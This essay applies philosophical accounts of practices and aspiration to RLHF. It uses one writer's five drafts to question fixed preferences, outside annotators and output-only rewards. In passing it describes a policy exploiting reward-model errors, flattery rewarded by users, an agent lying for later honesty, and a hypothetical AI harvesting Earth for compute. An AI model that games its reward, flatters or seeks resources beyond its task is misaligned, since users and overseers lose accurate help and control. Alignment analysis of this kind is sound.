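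MacIntyre's best-known example is a clever child who doesn't care about chess but loves sweets. An adult pays him in sweets to play and adds more if he wins. While the child plays only for the sweets, he has no reason not to cheat if he can get away with it. The adult hopes that he will come to care about the goods of chess itself, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and imagination. By cheating he could still win the sweets, but he would lose those goods. (A policy trained on a reward model's scores is in something like the first position, which is one way to describe why it exploits errors in the scores.)

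In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how someone can have a reason to pursue a value she doesn't yet grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet be moved by the value she will later see in the music. If she were moved only by what she already values, such as a good grade, she would have no reason to keep listening once she had it. Callard argues that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which stands in for a better reason she expects to have later. The student sees her present understanding as inadequate and is trying to replace it.

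On the first day the writer wasn't aspiring in this sense, since she thought a tribute was exactly the right thing to write. By draft 3 she was, because she suspected the notebook mattered, couldn't say how, and kept working to find out. An annotator who asked her at that point what she wanted would have got either an honest "I don't know" or an answer she already distrusted.

### What a computer can't do for someone

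Haoqi Zhang applied Brewer's idea to computing in 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Zhang argues that computers are machines for turning inputs into desired outputs, so they suit goals that somebody can specify. But the good of a dialectical activity isn't an output, and people's understanding of it keeps changing, so nobody has a finished description to encode. Zhang concludes that computers can never be enough to promote the values found in such activities.

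Zhang also argues that nobody can delegate such an activity. A parent who has a chatbot write the speech for her child's graduation party may get a better speech, but she won't have searched for the words that fit what she feels about her child, and that search was part of what made giving a speech worthwhile.

The argument about encoding is the weaker of the two. A program can take all five drafts as input and output a question about the notebook without its designers knowing where the question will lead. The fact that a computer turns inputs into outputs doesn't settle whether those outputs can help someone whose aims are still forming. The argument about delegation holds however capable the machine becomes, but it concerns what people should keep for themselves. It limits what an assistant should be used for without showing that the assistant learned the wrong thing.

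Zhang accepts that computers can free up time, connect people who are far apart and handle the practical side of a dialectical activity. Zhang's example is a research-training programme called Agile Research Studios, where software and regular meetings help a few mentors support many students. The students still lead their own projects, and the programme is meant to help them value research for itself.

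### Good mathematics

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer makes the broader claim that rational people don't have goals. He means that they fit their actions to practices rather than aiming for a final state of the world. He describes practices as networks of actions, habits, resources and standards that sustain and develop themselves. His main example comes from an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao about what makes mathematics good.

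Tao lists many qualities that a piece of mathematics can have, such as an elegant proof, a strong theorem or a clear exposition. He adds that the best work also belongs to a larger mathematical story, which leads to more good work of many kinds. Mathematicians sometimes sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what that something is.

A defender of goals could split this into a list of valuable results and a theory about which results lead to others, and say that mathematicians maximise the total value on the list. Grietzer thinks this split is artificial, because building on earlier good work and making later good work possible are part of what "good mathematics" means. Similarly, he says, a healthy tiger tends to still be healthy five minutes later, and an animal without that tendency wouldn't count as healthy now.

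The two pictures lead people to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose that freedom reliably makes people richer, healthier and longer-lived. Someone looking for a short list of basic values may conclude that freedom matters only as a means to wealth, health and long life. Grietzer would take the same facts as evidence that freedom is a real value, because it supports other goods and they support it. In his view, this is why people defend quantum physics by pointing to its applications without thinking that its value lies only in them.

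Grietzer sums up the structure as "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person makes the world kinder by kind means. The formula rules out shortcuts, so scientists who want to promote science scientifically would not commit fraud to spread the truth. He cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would sometimes have reason to do so.

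The formula works only if, among the things a mathematician can do as a mathematician, the best mathematics is also roughly the best way to bring about more good mathematics. Grietzer calls this empirical condition material efficacy, and he admits exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion to mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, that very dull calculation would be the most useful piece of mathematics.

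A practice can also reproduce bad work. An academic field might reward papers that attract imitators, who would then reward more of the same. Grietzer accepts that "anti-excellence" can spread itself, so people in the field can't identify good work by its power to generate more of the same and still have to judge its quality.

Draft 3 of the essay fits his account of mathematics well. As a finished piece, it is worse than draft 2, which is at least coherent. Draft 3 is valuable mainly because it made later drafts possible, and the writer kept going because she sensed it was promising.

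### From practices to RLHF

Neither Zhang nor Grietzer writes mainly about RLHF, so applying their arguments to it is an inference. That inference holds only where RLHF relies on something they deny.

In undated notes, Meaning Labs takes a similar step for inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version. In both methods, a machine infers a person's reward function from what the person does. Meaning Labs gives the example of a machine watching a man make coffee, who smells the beans, packs the pot carefully and whistles while he adjusts the flame. A human observer might guess that he enjoys making the coffee as well as drinking it. Meaning Labs argues that the machine isn't disposed to draw this conclusion, because its method gives such behaviour no special status. Telling the machine that the goal is to make coffee would be worse, since it might then make as much as possible as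 fast as possible. In the example, the man really values the camaraderie he hopes for after publishing a post on an AI alignment forum, and the coffee is only a small step towards that.

The example is about what the machine is likely to infer, not what it could represent. A reward function can give points for smelling the beans, but an annotator in ordinary RLHF would see only two cups of coffee, so the reward model would get no evidence about the whistling.

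The arguments about practices challenge four of RLHF's assumptions, one of which is that the reward exists before the judgement. On the first day, the writer had no view of draft 5 because nobody had written it. A defender can reasonably reply that a latent reward is only a disposition, a fact about what she would pick if she saw both texts. She did have such a disposition on the first day, and she would have picked the tribute. But developers want the disposition to show what she is trying to achieve, and three weeks later she would say that it didn't.

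RLHF also relies on people outside the activity to compare finished outputs. MacIntyre thought that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods. That is too strict if it means that only essayists can judge essays, since good readers do it all the time. But reading is also a skill that people develop, and an annotator with two drafts and a few minutes may not have read many essays of this kind. She would probably mark draft 3 below draft 2, which would be correct as a judgement of finished work, but she can't see that draft 3 is the one to continue.

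The next assumption is that standards hold still while the system trains. Suppose the writer could compare all five drafts with her opening aim in mind, and then again with her final one. The rankings might be:

| Aim | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Opening aim (a tribute) | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 |
| Final aim (the cost of generosity) | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Five drafts make ten pairs, and she reverses her choice on eight of them. Both times, she prefers draft 2 to draft 1 and draft 5 to draft 4. If a developer pools both sets of comparisons, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives drafts 2 and 5 a score of 0.42 each, draft 3 a score of 0, and drafts 1 and 4 a score of −0.42 each. A policy trained on these scores would favour the polished tribute and the finished essay equally, a view she didn't hold at any point in the month.

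In practice, the early data would be more limited than this. On the first day she could compare only versions of the tribute, so the reward model's score for draft 5 would be a guess based on whatever made one tribute better than another.

Finally, RLHF evaluates only the output. The reward model gives a text the same score whether the writer reached it through four earlier drafts or a chatbot gave it to her on the first morning. This is appropriate for a boiler manual. But in writing the essay, she came to understand something about her father, which was most of what the month was for, and the score leaves that out. The score may also leave out something about the text itself. On the first morning she would have ranked draft 5 fourth out of five, so she might well have turned it down.

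A chatbot trained to satisfy her opening request would have offered her an excellent draft 2. She might have thanked it and stopped there, and everyone would have given high ratings. Or she might have felt that something was wrong with the perfect tribute and reached the notebook in two days, because seeing a finished version of what you asked for is sometimes the quickest way to find out that you wanted something else. It isn't obvious which would happen more often.

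### Rewards for whole histories

The most technical reply is that a reward can depend on the whole history, including every draft, question and remark, rather than on a single text. Annotators would then compare two month-long sessions, one in which the assistant keeps polishing the tribute and another in which it asks what happened to the money in the notebook. A reward model could learn to score the second session higher.

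This removes the assumption that worth lies in the finished output. It also lets draft 3 get credit for what came after it. But there are many possible sessions, and each takes much longer to read than an essay. If an assistant could make any of ten suggestions at each of five drafts, there would be 100,000 sequences of suggestions.

The reply doesn't remove the other assumptions. Someone still has to judge the sessions from outside, by a standard that she already has and that doesn't change while the system trains.

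A reward can always represent what a practice requires, since any behaviour maximises a reward for behaving in exactly that way. Grietzer concedes this, and says that people who follow practices may still count as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. But this does little to answer the objection, because a developer could write down such a reward only if she already knew what a good editor would do at every moment.

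### Collecting feedback again

A developer can also collect new comparisons after people's views have changed, retrain on them, and drop the old ones or give them less weight. For the writer, using only the comparisons from the end of the month would correctly rank draft 5 first.

Collecting preference data repeatedly removes the assumption that people's standards stay the same between rounds. This suits slow changes that many people share, such as a growing dislike of flattery in chatbots. But the writer's standards changed over a month and for one essay. A developer who then learned her final standard would be too late to help with that essay, and the standard wouldn't fit the next one, which she will again start with a half-formed idea. The way her aims develop carries over from one essay to the next, but new comparisons of finished essays don't record it.

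The newer judgement isn't always better, either. MacIntyre notes that Homer's word for virtue could apply to physical strength, and that translating it as "excellence" only relocates the difference between Homer and us. A developer who knows that a standard has changed still doesn't know which version to train on. If the writer had spent the month with a chatbot that encouraged every grievance, she might have stopped at draft 4 and defended it. A developer who asked her again would have recorded that judgement too, and the formal work on changing rewards gives no neutral answer about which of her selves to serve.

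### A system that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell and others have proposed that AI systems be uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. A system like this has a reason to ask before it acts.

For example, suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the writer wants a tribute and a 30% chance that she wants something like draft 5. If she wants a tribute, draft 2 is worth 10 to her and draft 5 is worth 2. If she wants the other essay, draft 2 is worth 1 and draft 5 is worth 10. Writing draft 2 at once has an expected value of 7.3, and writing draft 5 has one of 4.4. If the time and annoyance of a question subtract 1, asking first has an expected value of 9, so the assistant asks.

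She answers truthfully that she wants a tribute. The assistant's uncertainty disappears and it writes draft 2.

The system acted correctly by its own standards, but it failed her because it treated her aim as a fixed fact that she knew and it did not. Making a system uncertain about the reward in this way drops the assumption that the developer knows the reward in advance, but it still assumes that a settled reward exists.

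A better version would assign some probability to her aim changing as she writes. The assistant might then offer her material and questions instead of a finished piece, even after she had told it what she wanted. It would need a good idea of how aims develop, and it could consider only changes it was able to describe. That second limit used to seem to rule out this approach, but a language model can describe a very wide range of subjects that an essay might turn out to be about. It is harder to decide when to take her at her word. Most people who ask for a tribute want one, and they would soon tire of an assistant that kept hinting at deeper subjects.

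### Scoring how an assistant helps

Of the four replies, the most promising is to score how the assistant helps. The assistant's role is closer to an editor's than a writer's, and editing has its own standards. A good editor reads closely, tells the writer when a draft avoids its subject, asks about odd details and leaves the decisions to her. These standards could stay much the same through all five drafts even though the writer's aim changed, so a reward model could score the editing without predicting what the essay should become.

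Grietzer calls such work a support practice. His example is a couples' therapist, whose work is closely tied to a relationship but clearly distinct from it. He thinks AI alignment theory should mainly be about support practices, which is a more modest task than working out what human flourishing is.

Scoring how the assistant helps removes the assumption that only the output counts, and it makes the lack of a prior goal much less damaging. It accounts for who does the work only if the input shows who wrote which sentences. Even then, a crude score for leaving the work to the writer would reward an assistant for being unhelpful. Annotators would also still have to recognise good editing, and one with only a few minutes may prefer the editor who overpraised draft 2.

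It can be unclear where a practice ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician would be doing mathematics if it harvested the Earth for computing power. He thinks practices have natural boundaries that exclude harvesting the Earth, but he grants that the question isn't simple. A devoted support system could also do harm, like a marriage therapist on Mars that plunders the Earth to serve one couple better. Grietzer's solution is to add general virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply whatever one is doing. An editing assistant faces a milder version of this boundary problem. Looking up the father's county court records, for example, might count as research or as prying.

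### Reinforcement learning for a practice

Grietzer's essay ends with an appendix on how to train such a system with reinforcement learning. This suggests that he objects to the pursuit of goals by any available means, not to rewards as such.

He gives a rough formula for an agent that values some quality of action, such as honesty. The agent scores each possible action by adding two amounts. The first depends on how honest the action is, and the second, which has a lower maximum, depends on how much honesty the agent can expect from itself later. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3, and an assistant is choosing what to tell the writer about draft 2.

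| What the assistant says | Honesty now | Honesty later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft avoids its real subject | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| The same point, put more gently, so that she stays willing to listen | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| The draft is superb, so that she will trust a hundred honest comments later | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant chooses the gentle version, giving up a little honesty now for more later. But no amount of later honesty can justify the lie, though an agent that maximised its total honesty over time might well tell it.

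In the appendix, a reward model, probably built on a language model, rates each action for the quality in question. The total reward for that quality levels off as it grows. Grietzer lists conditions the quality must meet for this to work.

| Condition | Grietzer's illustration |
|---|---|
| Rewarding good examples teaches the system to act well in new situations | None given |
| Acting well builds up the resources for acting well again | An actor can build skill and contacts by starting at a regional theatre, without first becoming president of the United States to attract good directors |
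| The system can always become more capable without losing the quality | A kind engineering manager can keep learning effective methods without becoming ruthless |
| The trained system can serve as the basis for a new reward model that experts consider a better judge of the quality, and the step can be repeated | None given |

The last condition addresses the complaint that standards stay fixed. As the system gets better at editing, it also becomes a better judge of editing, and the next round of training uses that improved judge. The standard develops through the activity, much as Brewer's singer learns what she is listening for. The condition also calls for experts, which partly addresses the complaint about outsiders. One danger is that the experts' taste will drift towards what the system produces, because they will spend much of their time reading its work. They would then approve each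 new judge without noticing a problem.

The condition about capability may fail for honesty in a commercial chatbot. If users reward flattery, as many did during the GPT-4o update, an honest assistant might at some point have to become less honest to score better on the ratings its developer also uses. Grietzer offers no experiments, so which qualities would pass is an open question.

He does give a reason to expect training to favour this structure. An agent that pursues a goal by any means tends to reward parts of itself, or of its organisation, that later distort the goal. He imagines a government that creates a secret police to protect democracy and raises their funding whenever they report an enemy, so the police grow and democracy suffers. If every part of the system has to promote democracy democratically, success strengthens democratic habits at every level. The analogy is suggestive,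 but it assumes that the people or the reward model can tell democratic actions from undemocratic ones. If they judge wrongly, the mistake would also be reinforced throughout the system.

Ordinary RLHF for chatbots is closer to Grietzer's proposal than his opening claim suggests. By a consequentialist agent he means, roughly, one whose ranking of whole histories of the world hardly depends on which action it took, if everything else in the history stays the same. A reward for a single reply instead scores the action itself, and the policy gets no reward for what happens in the world afterwards. His argument against goals therefore applies more strongly to agents trained on long-run results, such as a user's satisfaction after a year. His objection still applies to single-reply RLHF's use of outside judges and a fixed standard.

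### What could count as evidence

Some versions of the objection can't be tested. When the writer finishes draft 5, one person can say that she created a new aim and another that she discovered what she had wanted all along, but both would predict the same behaviour. Even a program that correctly predicted draft 5 on the first day wouldn't settle the disagreement, because an aim can be predicted before it exists.

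An experiment could test whether people's early comparisons predict their later ones, and whether any change comes from doing the work. Researchers could ask people who are about to write a personal essay to state their aim and rank several sample essays on the same subject. One group would then write five drafts, another would read the five drafts of someone in the first group, and a third would do something unrelated for the same amount of time. Everyone would then rank the samples again.

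If the writers changed no more than the people who did something unrelated, their changes would look like ordinary noise, and the objection would be seriously weakened. If the writers and the readers changed equally, aims would develop, but people could learn as much from outside an activity as from inside it, and well-prepared annotators would be good enough. If the objection is right, the writers will change most, they will keep to their new rankings a month later, and experienced readers who don't know which ranking came first will tend to find the later one more discerning. That last result is needed to show that the rankings improved as well as changed.

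There is already a little relevant evidence. In the PRISM dataset, what people valued beforehand was only weakly linked to why they later chose a reply. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, though it may have more ordinary explanations. Philosophers have also questioned whether Brewer's picture of people as drawn towards an activity's good fits psychologists' findings about motivation.

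An experiment closer to RLHF would train two writing assistants, one on comparisons of finished texts and one on comparisons of whole sessions, and assign writers to them at random. After three months, researchers could ask whether the writers still stood by what they had written, whether its subject had changed as they worked, and what they could now do without help. If the two groups did not differ, the objection might still be true of human life, but it would give developers no reason to change how they train a writing assistant.

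How much the objection matters in practice also depends on how common such cases are. Someone who asks how to bleed a radiator knows what she wants, and comparing finished answers suits her well. Researchers could use conversation logs to estimate roughly how often people's aims change, if they separated users who corrected a misunderstood request from users who came to want something else. The logs would miss anyone who accepted the first polished answer and never discovered there was more to look for.
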